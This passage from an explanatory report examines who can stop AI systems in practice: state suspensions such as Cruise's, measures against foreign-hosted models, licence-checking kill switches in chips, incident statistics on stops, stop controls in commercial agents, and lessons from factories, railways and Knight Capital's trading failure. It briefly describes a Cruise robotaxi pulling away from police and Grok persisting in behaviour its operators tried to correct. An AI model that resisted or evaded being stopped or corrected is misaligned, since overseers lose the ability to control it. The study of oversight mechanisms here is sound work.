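In October 2023, a much narrower stop also spread beyond its original scope. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended permits held by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, three weeks after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The department's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the legal grounds, including findings that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology.

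The suspension covered Cruise's commercial driverless service and driverless testing, but not testing with a safety driver. It had no end date. The California DMV told Cruise how to apply to have its permits reinstated and would decide whether the company had met the requirements. The department kept a good deal of discretion, but Cruise knew which published rules the department was applying.

California's authority ended at the state line, but within days Cruise also stopped driverless operations in Austin, Houston, Phoenix and Miami. It had started in Miami only the day before, according to TechSpot's *Cruise halts its driverless taxi operations nationwide to rebuild public trust*. Supervised driving continued. In a post quoted by Fortune (2023), Cruise said it had decided to "proactively pause" its driverless fleets to rebuild public trust. The decision was voluntary only in that California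 could not require it, since federal regulators were also investigating Cruise.

In both cases the stop extended beyond the order's legal reach. Cruise could easily have limited its stop to California, since a car is either in the state or outside it, and it could have resumed in Texas without California's permission. Anthropic wanted to keep serving Americans but had no way to separate them from foreigners, and it needed the US government's permission to resume even in Tokyo. Cruise chose to go further than it had to, so its decision is weak evidence of how far a state can enforce an order. Anthropic's case suggests that, before setting an order's scope, the issuer should check whether the executor can distinguish who or what the order covers.

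### When the model is hosted abroad

The United States could reach foreign users because the company was American. A government whose citizens use a model on foreign servers has authority over the users but not the servers. Suppose the furniture shop is French, its agents run on a model in a Virginia data centre, and a French authority considers that model dangerous. France has no right to send officials into the data centre, but it can act indirectly in several ways.

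| Measure | Who carries it out | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Block access from France | Network operators, or the developer | The model everywhere else, and French users who disguise their location |
| Restrict payments | Banks and card companies | Free services, prepaid use and customers who pay from abroad |
| Restrict chips | Chipmakers and exporters | Every chip already delivered |
| Act against a local branch | The branch, under threat of fines or seizure | The foreign servers, unless the parent company obeys |
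| Ask the host state | American authorities | Everything, until they agree and find a domestic power to use |

Blocking by place can work fairly well, and websites already do it for many purposes. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users there, left it open elsewhere, and restored it about four weeks later after changing its privacy information and age checks. Some Italians used virtual private networks to appear to be in another country, but the stop reached roughly as far as the authority could lawfully order.

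A French network block still wouldn't affect the French shop's program if it ran on a server in Ireland, because its requests would come from an Irish address. The French authority could more simply order the shop itself to stop, but it could do this only with companies it could identify.

Payment restrictions take longer to work, because they reduce a company's income without shutting down its servers. Chip controls take longer still, and only a few countries make chips or equipment that others can't easily replace. Refusing to sell chips may prevent a rival from training its next model, but has no immediate effect on the current one.

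Acting against a local branch is probably the strongest measure a country can take alone. The EU can use its market powers this way against a foreign developer that wants to keep European customers. This works much less well against a company with no staff, assets or sales in the country, and even less well for published weights, which people can run without the developer.

Only the host state can directly force the servers to stop. Another state can ask it to, but the outcome depends on the host's goodwill and its own law. Even H.R. 9917 would not let American officials issue an order based only on a French request.

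### Chips that need permission to work

A control in the chip could give a government more direct influence over computers abroad. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in *Secure, Governable Chips* that advanced chips contain a protected module. The module would check for a valid, up-to-date licence and block or slow the chip if there isn't one. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a design from September 2025, spreads the check over thousands of small security blocks inside each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them.

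The basic procedure resembles the lapsing permission that the furniture shop gave its agents:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity and a *public key*, a number with which the chip can check signatures but can't make them.
2. The chip generates a random number and sends it with its identity to the licensing body.
3. The licensing body looks up the chip in its records and decides whether it may continue.
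4. If so, it writes a licence that contains the random number and an allowance, such as 30 days of operation, and signs it with a secret *private key*.
5. The chip checks the signature and confirms that the random number is the one it sent. This prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.
6. The chip counts down the allowance as it works, and stops or slows when none is left.

The licensing body orders a stop by refusing to renew the chips' licences. It does not need to contact the chips, so the owner could not avoid the stop for long by cutting the data centre's internet connection. But the stop takes 15 to 30 days if chips renew a 30-day licence every 15 days. Shorter licences would stop the chips sooner but, as with the shop's agents, would make a failure of the licensing service more disruptive.

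The licensing body can set the scope of a stop order only by choosing which chips it refuses to license. It can stop one chip by refusing that chip's identity, or a cluster by refusing every identity registered to the building. To stop the chips in a country, it needs to know where they are now, and sales records show only where they first went. It can check a chip's location by measuring how quickly the chip answers a trusted computer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds over fibre is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays make most estimates less precise, and even a 1,000-kilometre radius around Paris includes many countries.

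Like other controls in a chip, a licence can't single out one user's work. If a model runs on several clusters, refusing a licence to one may move the work to another. Older chips without the licensing mechanism would keep running.

The most important political choice is who holds the private key. If the United States holds it alone, it can eventually stop a chip in Paris without asking France, and France can do nothing to keep the chip running. States could instead share control, so that renewing a licence needs signatures from *k* of *n* key holders. Any *n* − *k* + 1 holders can then stop the chip by refusing to sign. With five holders and three required signatures, it takes three refusals. If the United States and China must both sign, either can stop a chip in the other's territory. If one signature is enough, each can keep its own chips running. A rule that makes it easy to stop a chip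 therefore also makes it easy for one government to use the licence as a threat.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes building kill switches into them. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch would create a single point of failure for hackers and hostile states to exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave American officials backdoor access and turned out to have security flaws. A few days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any.

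Reber's security objection is strong, because a stolen signing key or a flaw in the check could affect a vast number of machines at once. Splitting the key among several holders would reduce the risk of theft but not the risk of a flaw. The reaction to the Fable order also supports his point about trust. European politicians were alarmed that Washington could switch off a model, and they would presumably object even more to buying computers that needed regular American permission.

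Legislation and working technology have concentrated on the easier problem of finding chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips, but not a switch to turn them off. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that customers could install to estimate where its chips are. The software might reveal that a chip had been smuggled, but it doesn't give anyone the power to turn the chip off.

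### Agreements between governments

Some proposals would have governments agree on a halt instead of imposing one on each other. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In September Amodei proposed evaluators inside the companies and coordinated checks as models become more capable, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his essay the same day. Perez points out that these proposals concern the pace of development and leave open how anyone would stop a system that is already running. A foreign government could influence when the next model is developed, but would gain no authority to stop current agents.

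The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that advocates a halt, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that goes much further. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and moves AI chips into monitored facilities. Each government would be mainly responsible for stopping forbidden work on its own territory, but the others could check that it had done so. China, for instance, would have a treaty right to complain about a training run in Texas and demand information about it, but the US government would normally have to give the order to the data centre. No such treaty is in force, and a government that secretly wanted to continue would have a strong reason to resist inspection.

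On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Reuters reported, with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither announcement gives one country authority to stop a system in the other.

A channel could still help in a case like the July attack on Hugging Face. Suppose agents on American servers were breaking into a Chinese bank. The bank could defend its own network, but only someone in the United States could shut down the agents. A Chinese official with a number to call might avoid several days of confusion. The American who answered would have to find out which company was running the agents, which Hugging Face could not do, and persuade that company to act. If it refused, export-control law would be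 a poor tool, because the company could comply by cutting off every foreign user while its own agents in Virginia kept attacking the bank.

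## Who stops AI systems in practice?

Government stop orders such as the one against Fable attract attention partly because they are rare. Most AI systems that cause harm never receive one, and many are never stopped at all. Perez made the fullest count, examining about 1,400 reported incidents to find out what, if anything, had stopped the system in each.

Perez took his cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue modelled on aviation accident registries and maintained by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. An incident in the database is an alleged harm, or near harm, that would not have happened without an AI system. Perez used the May 2026 version, which held 1,480 incidents and predates both the June order to Anthropic and the July attack on Hugging Face. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his categories and dropped another 187 because AI was incidental to the harm,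 which left 1,213.

### Two models as coders

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified ("coded") each incident without access to each other's answers. Both worked from the database's summary and up to eight reports on the incident, and answered three questions:

1. Was an AI system central to the harm?
2. What stopped the system? The options were an automatic cutoff inside it, a private organisation's decision, a cutoff by a platform or cloud provider, a court order, an order from a regulator or other executive body, or nothing.
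3. Could a stop have worked? It might have been available and used, available but not used, possible but absent, or impossible even in principle. If it was possible but absent, the coder recorded whether the technology or the legal authority was missing.

The models gave the same answer to the first question in 91% of incidents, to the second in 80% and to the third in 60%. The 80% overstates how well they agreed, because most incidents end in "nothing" and two careless coders would often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa was 0.46 for the second question, which implies chance agreement of about 63%, and 0.32 for the third. In the last of three pilots, kappa for the second question had reached 0.77, so the categories were harder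 to apply to the full set than the pilots had suggested.

Perez settled some of the disagreements between the two models himself, including those about agentic systems and physical harm, and used six fixed rules to settle others. For the rest, he chose the answer less favourable to his thesis, for example by counting a stop when only one model had found one. He fixed the categories before the models coded any of the 1,400 incidents. But he registered the rules for disagreements on 1 July 2026, after both models had finished and he had seen their disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents. Registration still prevented him from changing the rules once he saw the overall results.

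Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed and changed his coding of five. He had chosen hard cases, so this doesn't mean that a fifth of all the agreed answers are wrong. The article is a preprint and may not have been peer reviewed yet.

### Four in five kept going

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80%), nothing stopped the system. The share is 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, and would be about 86% if the contested cases were coded the other way, so the result depends little on how Perez settled disagreements.

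| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of the 241 stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a regulator or other executive body | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 | 13% |

In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch, after it began posting racist and antisemitic messages. In 2021 California's DMV suspended the driverless-testing permit of Pony.ai, a self-driving vehicle company. In 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Of the 41 court orders, 28 were based on public law, such as constitutional or human rights law, and 13 on private claims, such as contract or tort.

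The table has no row for users. The coding scheme included an item on who triggered each stop, but Perez did not score it separately. If customers complained and a company then withdrew its product, the incident would count as the company's decision. The study can therefore show which kind of institution halted a system, but little about who prompted it to act.

The definition of a stop is also hard to apply consistently. A withdrawal after the harm is complete does not count, so Perez records no stop for a security robot that ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall, although the mall took its robots off patrol within days. Yet he counts Uber's 2018 suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, which looks much like the mall's withdrawal. He also counts an Australian judgment that set aside a debt from the government's automated "robodebt" system,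 although the government had already stopped raising debts that way. A few doubtful cases would hardly change the 80%, but they make the smaller counts in the table less certain.

A bigger problem is that the incidents are not a random sample. Most are recent, and a fake video that thousands of people see is more likely to reach the database than a quiet failure inside a firm. Successful stops are especially easy to miss. Suppose operators halt half of all faulty systems in time, and outsiders report 10% of those cases and 40% of the rest. Of 1,000 faults, the database would then contain 50 that operators stopped and 200 that they didn't, a stop rate of 20% when the true rate is 50%. The database does accept near harms, which should include some successful stops, but it doesn't label them, so nobody can count them.

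The same bias probably affects automatic cutoffs most. Perez concludes that the technical side of stopping, which AI safety researchers have studied most, was decisive least often. But a cutoff that works perfectly prevents the harm, so there may be nothing to report. Microsoft also needed a technical means of taking Tay offline after it decided to do so.

### Missing authority or missing technology

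Of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez classifies 340 as cases where a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not in place. Perez classifies no incident as impossible to stop, but "possible" is defined broadly and includes stops that would have required inventing new technology.

Among the 632, legal authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126. An operator can normally switch off its own system without permission, but in many of these cases no law or institution could make the operator do so. This makes missing authority hard to separate from an available stop that nobody used, and the two models split between those two answers in 273 of the 972 incidents. Perez's main example of missing authority is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Wisconsin's Supreme Court heard a challenge to its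 use in sentencing and allowed it to continue, with cautions, so one could fairly say that the court had the power to stop it and chose not to.

Which element was missing depended on the type of harm. Authority was missing in 92% of cases of economic harm, 90% of cases of harm to society and 83% of cases involving information, such as fake videos, but in only 20% of cases involving physical harm.

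Part of the reason is how much time there is to intervene. A fake video does harm for as long as it stays up, so an order to delete it can still do some good days later, and a platform can carry it out with a few clicks. But the victim may have no right to demand deletion, or the person who posted the video may live abroad. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 filled one such gap without new technology, by giving platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. A car crash, by contrast, is over in seconds. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky, and the driver died. No regulator could have intervened in time, whatever its powers, so only a better system inside the car would have helped.

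Chatbots were involved in 18 of the 51 cases of physical harm where technology was lacking, mostly through self-harm or medical advice. In these 18 cases, the missing technology was presumably a reliable way to recognise a dangerous conversation while it was happening.

The other part of the reason is a coding rule that told the models to classify harm from AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap. Perez chose this rule because he thinks the main things missing are a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. Most of his other choices in doubtful cases work against his thesis, but this one favours it. Both models cited the rule in their reasons for 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 counted as technical instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%, though that is an extreme assumption because takedowns are often technically easy. Perez tests a milder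 assumption by reversing only the 78 cases that the rule settled after a disagreement, which lowers the share to between 68% and 77%. He acknowledges that the finding depends heavily on how these harms are classified.

There is also no separate agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps, because Perez recorded it only after settling disagreements. All these judgements are about something that didn't happen. News reports often describe the damage well and the company's controls badly, so a model that reads eight of them may have little information for judging whether a stop was available.

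### Systems that act on their own

Perez calls a system *agentic* if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with limited supervision. A self-driving car is agentic, but automatic emergency braking is not. *Assistive* systems help a person decide. Only 120 of the 1,213 incidents involved agentic systems, and 81 of those caused physical harm.

Stops became more common as autonomy rose. This table combines Perez's stop rates with his figures on what was missing. The row for unused stops was calculated by subtraction, and its total matches his figure of 340.

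| | Non-agentic | Assistive | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |
| Somebody or something stopped it | 155 (18%) | 48 (23%) | 38 (32%) |
| Stop available but not used | 190 (22%) | 103 (49%) | 47 (39%) |
| Legal authority missing | 467 (53%) | 34 (16%) | 5 (4%) |
| Technology missing | 71 (8%) | 25 (12%) | 30 (25%) |

The odds of a stop were about three times as high for agentic systems as for non-agentic ones when the type of harm was held constant. Perez says he can't tell from the evidence whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or the machines are more dangerous. Another possible explanation is that a robotaxi has a known operator and often a permit that a regulator can suspend, whereas a person who makes fake images at home has neither. The models' labels also matched less often for how autonomous a system was than for what stopped it, though Perez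 reviewed the contested cases himself.

The table shows that in 47 of the 82 agentic incidents that nobody halted, Perez judged that a stop was available but went unused. In the other 35, a stop was possible but absent, and 30 of those lacked the technology. His conclusion that agentic systems mostly lack the technical capacity for a stop is therefore true only of those 35. Better switches would have done little in the 47 cases unless somebody had also had a reason, or a duty, to use them.

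The study is less relevant to the furniture shop's agents than a reader might expect from the word "agentic". Of the 30 agentic cases that lacked technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. Excluding physical harm leaves 11 agentic incidents in which a stop was possible but absent. Eight lacked technology and three lacked authority, too few to support much of a conclusion.

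The catalogue contains only two cases of resistance to being stopped. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting remarks about South Africa into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is clearly a case of a system trying to prevent its own shutdown. The catalogue ends in May 2026, so it can't show how common such behaviour has become since then.

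### Stop buttons in thirty commercial agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents thirty prominent software agent products as of 31 December 2025: twelve chat assistants, five agents that mainly operate a browser or device, and thirteen business platforms. Seven of the researchers used public material to fill in 45 fields for each product, including one on emergency stops.

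Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop twenty of the thirty agents they reviewed. Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n run autonomously but have no documented stop. On some business platforms, the only option is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. This partly supports MuleSoft's complaint that its competitors lack finer controls, and it comes from researchers who, unlike MuleSoft, have no product to sell.

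Other controls give people a chance to prevent an action or notice a mistake. Three products that work through typed commands ask for confirmation before sensitive steps such as editing files, and four browser agents ask before steps such as payments. Five products let the user watch critical actions live. Users of Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet can't easily intervene after they submit a task and before it finishes. HubSpot's agents ask for approval by default, but a business can set them to start automatically and work in the background without approval. Ten of the thirty show a detailed record of what the agent did, while twelve offer no way to monitor usage or only notify the user when they reach a limit.

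An outsider who wants an agent stopped gets less help. Twenty-one products have no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Only seven publish stable technical identifiers and internet addresses that a website could check, and six make their traffic look like an ordinary Chrome browser's. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, so a website can confirm where they came from.

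*The 2025 AI Agent Index* appeared in June 2026 in the proceedings of FAccT, a peer-reviewed computing conference. It follows a broader first edition that covered 67 agents, and the project's website still presented the 2025 edition that month. According to the site, safety evaluations of the agent itself have been published for only four of the thirteen most autonomous agents.

Like Perez's study, the index depends on what becomes public. HubSpot may have a stop button that its public material doesn't mention. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the thirty. They also ran no experiments, so a product can count among the twenty with a documented stop even if its button ends the conversation but leaves a sub-agent running or a payment in the bank's queue.

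## How do other industries divide the power to stop?

The buyer of an AI agent often can't tell from the maker's documents what its stop button halts. Factory workers face the same problem with emergency stop buttons, and an international standard requires machine builders to make clear what each button stops. The standard, ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines a button's *span of control* as the predetermined section of machinery that it controls.

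### Which machines one button halts

An emergency-stop button's span, meaning the equipment it stops, is normally the whole machine. *ISO13850*, a guide from the emergency-stop switch maker IDEC, quotes an exception that allows a designer to divide a line of linked machines into several spans if stopping all of them could create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. A person standing at a button must then be able to identify its span, and the machine's instructions must describe it. Pressing one button must not create a hazard in any span or prevent another button from working.

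Suppose a factory makes the furniture shop's lamps on a line of three machines. A saw cuts steel tube and drops a piece onto a conveyor every four seconds. The conveyor carries the pieces into a spray booth, where fans extract the flammable vapour from the lacquer. A worker's sleeve catches in the conveyor, and a colleague presses the nearest emergency stop button.

If that button controls only the saw, the conveyor keeps pulling while he looks for another button. If it controls only the conveyor, the saw drops 15 more tubes a minute onto the stationary belt, where people are trying to free her. If it cuts the power to all three machines, the fans stop too and vapour collects around everyone. The button should stop the saw, the conveyor and the sprayer but leave the fans running. ISO 13850 allows for this because it requires that an emergency stop not impair other protective functions, such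 as fire suppression.

The standard requires a design that lets a person press the stop button without considering the effects, so the designer has to consider them beforehand. Once the button is pressed, the machinery stays stopped until somebody resets the button by hand, and the reset must not restart the machinery. The instructions must also tell users to inspect the machinery for the reason it was stopped before they reset anything.

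The weakest part of the scheme is how users learn a button's span. The standard discourages words and symbols on the button and its yellow background, and IDEC explains that reading them could make people hesitate. The span must therefore be marked elsewhere, and Leuze, which makes industrial sensors, complains that the standard does not clearly define how to mark a limited span. To extend a stop beyond one machine, Leuze describes a system in which each machine sends its stop signal to a central control, which passes it on to the other machines in the span.

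A separate standard, IEC 60204-1, covers how a machine stops. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the standard's three categories. The table applies them to the saw, using invented times.

| Stop category | Power to the motor | What the saw does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | The blade coasts for 40 seconds |
| 1 | Kept on until the machine has stopped, then cut | The motor brakes the blade in 4 seconds, then goes dead |
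| 2 | Kept on throughout | The motor brakes the blade in 4 seconds and stays live |

Here, cutting the power at once leaves the blade turning ten times as long, even though it sounds like the safest choice. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, Category 2 is for changes of operating mode and is not allowed as an emergency stop.

### Bystanders, trained operators and railway staff

These standards define what a stop does but not who should be allowed to order one. Perez compares three industries that assign this authority differently.

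Anyone present may stop an escalator, but people don't always do so. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and the steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Riders already had the button and the right to press it before the campaign, though one rescue can't prove that the campaign worked.

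Publicising an escalator's emergency stop button also carries a risk, because a needless stop can throw riders off balance. Washington's transit authority once kept its buttons inconspicuous because it feared pranksters, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. London fines people who activate an emergency system without reasonable cause.

A chemical plant can't let just anyone shut it down, because an abrupt halt may release the heat, pressure or gas that the running process controls. American federal rules therefore assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators, who follow written procedures, much as the head buyer did with her purchasing agent. Automatic systems back them up by bringing the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold or, in a common design, when the systems lose power or signal. Feldgoise and colleagues cite these systems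 as an established form of kill switch.

Letting only experts decide when to stop can keep the worker who notices the danger first from speaking up. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown, while the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. This division seems a good model for companies that run AI agents, where a finance clerk may notice that agents are issuing bad refunds but not know how to stop them cleanly.

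Experts can also misread what they see. In 2014, alarms at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, showed high pressure in the equipment. The operators blamed a familiar problem with condensed liquid in the vent pipes, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical. Its release killed four workers. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake on 27 June 2026, when they looked at the right test and advised letting it run.

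On a railway, stopping one train affects the trains behind it, so passengers, drivers and controllers each have a role in stopping a train. On current British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes only if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely. Staff also have to hold back the trains behind.

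At Holland Park station in London in 2013, an electrical fault in a motor filled a carriage with smoke. Passengers pulled the alarm and it worked as designed, but nobody told them that the crew had received it. Seeing no response and unable to open the doors, about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. Ten years later, around 100 passengers left a train by themselves at Clapham Common. A company that lets customers report a dangerous agent should acknowledge each report at once, or people may try something riskier.

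### Nested stops in electronic trading

Electronic trading resembles AI services more closely than any of these. Software acts within fractions of a second, often for many clients, through systems that belong to someone else. Regulators have also required stops at several levels, from one trader's orders to a whole market.

In the European Union, the narrowest powers to stop come from Delegated Regulation 2017/589. Article 12 requires an investment firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. An unexecuted order is an offer to buy or sell that nobody has yet accepted. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for each order, so that it can cancel the orders from one source and leave the rest.

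A firm may do this through a menu rather than a single button. CQG built the *Emergency Controls* page in its trading software in response to the EU rules. The page lets the user choose a scope, such as a customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm, and narrow the request further, for example to buy orders only. The software then displays a confirmation prompt with an instruction to review the criteria carefully. With an ISO 13850 button, the designer sets the scope beforehand and the user only has to press it. CQG's page allows a much narrower stop, but the user has to work out the scope during the emergency.

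Some brokers let clients trade directly under the broker's trading code. Article 21 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires those brokers to monitor such orders and to be able to block or cancel some of them automatically. So the broker can't leave it to clients to stop orders, even though the clients run the software. H.R. 9917 would put a similar duty on the largest AI developers.

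American rules focus more on blocking bad orders than on cancelling them later. Rule 15c3-5, the *market-access rule*, requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that are erroneous or that exceed preset credit and capital limits. The limits apply to each customer and to the broker as a whole. The broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

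The exchange has its own cut-off in case the firm fails to act. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/584, as set out in the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a trading venue must be able to suspend a member's or a trader's access on its own initiative, or at the request of the member, the firm that clears its trades or the regulator. The venue must also be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders at the member's request when the member cannot delete them itself for technical reasons.

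The widest stop applies to everyone in a market. American exchanges suspend trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day at any hour. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A narrower rule pauses trading in a single share, usually for five minutes, when its price moves too far.

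| Stop | Issuer | Trigger | Restart rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU kill functionality | The investment firm | The firm judges that there is an emergency | None in Article 12 |
| US market-access controls | The broker, through automatic checks | An erroneous order, or one above a preset limit | No general procedure; the broker decides |
| Exchange cut-off (EU and UK) | The exchange, sometimes at another party's request | Trouble with one member or trader | Largely up to the exchange |
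| US market-wide halt | The exchanges, automatically | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% | After 15 minutes, or the next trading day for a 20% fall |

Only the market-wide halt has a precise restart rule. That rule is easy to write because the halt exists to give traders time to think, so nobody has to prove that a fault has been fixed before trading resumes. A restart rule is harder to write for a firm whose software has malfunctioned, because waiting 15 minutes won't fix the software.

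### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident in unusual detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in a router called SMARS, which split each incoming "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. SMARS ran on eight servers. In late July Knight's staff installed new code, but a technician missed one server, so that server still had an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003. In 2005 it moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg that a parent order was complete, and never retested the function. The new code reused the setting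 that had once switched Power Peg on.

When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, it began sending child orders without counting how many shares it had already traded. It turned 212 parent orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without having them.

From about 8:01 a.m. an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order, and the monitoring screen didn't display it.

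Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running Power Peg too.

| Scope of stop | Would it have limited the loss? |
|---|---|
| One customer or one share | Hardly, because the trades were in 154 different shares |
| The eighth server | Yes at first, but staff didn't know which server was at fault, and the attempted repair spread the problem |
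| The router | Yes, while most of Knight's other trading continued |
| All of Knight's trading | Yes, but it would also have stopped a great deal of healthy business |
| Knight's access to one exchange | Only partly, because the router sent orders to several trading centres |
| The whole market | Yes, but the fall in the index came nowhere near the trigger, and everyone else would have stopped too |

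Disconnecting the whole router would have been the best option. It normally handled about 1% of trading in American listed shares, or roughly a tenth of Knight's total, so most of the firm's business could have continued. The technicians could also have disconnected it without knowing which server was faulty. When the cause is uncertain, stopping the system one level above the suspected fault is often better than attempting a precise repair while it is running.

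The command to stop also had to block new trading orders. A kill function that only cancelled unexecuted orders would have achieved little, because the router would have replaced them almost immediately and millions of others had already become trades.

The speed of a stop mattered as much as its scope. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, so a cut-off tied to the $2 million limit would have acted within about a second. If a person had disconnected the router after five minutes, Knight would have lost about $51 million, assuming the loss grew steadily. The SEC found that Knight had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group, but none for the router or the firm's total exposure. It also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it.

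The market-access rule already required such controls in 2012, but the rule alone was not enough. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

### Which features suit AI systems

The trading rule that applies best to AI agents is the duty to know who or what is behind each buy or sell order. For the furniture shop, this means giving each agent separate credentials.

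The comparison that Knight failed to make would also work well for AI agents. The shop's refund system could compare the refunds agents request with the returns the warehouse has received, and block further payments when the two diverge. This check would work even if nobody knew why the agents had gone wrong, and it doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

The stop categories for machines apply more loosely to AI agents. Killing an agent's program resembles category 0, and settling its unfinished work before revoking its credentials resembles category 1. Pausing an agent but letting it keep its credentials resembles category 2, which machine builders are not allowed to use for emergency stops. Some component may need to keep running, though, like the fans in the spray booth, so somebody should find out what else depends on an AI system before switching it off. In July 2013, firefighters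 in Quebec followed railway instructions and shut down a burning locomotive on a parked oil train. The locomotive had been supplying air to the train's brakes, and the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without the air brakes. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and caught fire, killing 47 people.

Aviation is a better model than a stock exchange for restarting after a fault. The American regulator grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes and before investigators had established a cause. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the repairs every aircraft needed before flying again. Grounding the whole fleet made sense because the aircraft shared a design flaw involving their software. The US government also suspended deepwater drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, but a court blocked the order, faulting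 officials for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. AI agents in the same fleet are more like the aircraft than the rigs.

Unlike AI agents, aircraft and factory machines don't copy themselves. Once someone switches off a saw, it can't start again in another building, and no new saws appear on the line while people look for the fault. A sign beside a stop button can therefore list the machines the button stops, but a fixed list of agents would soon be out of date.

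AI services also lack a single gateway like an exchange's. Every order sent to an exchange must pass through the exchange's own systems, which can refuse it whatever the sender's software does. An AI agent may email a supplier, pay a bill and edit a database through three unrelated companies, and none of them can block the other two actions. The developer's servers and a relay such as MuleSoft's come closest to a single gateway, but each can refuse only the traffic that passes through it.

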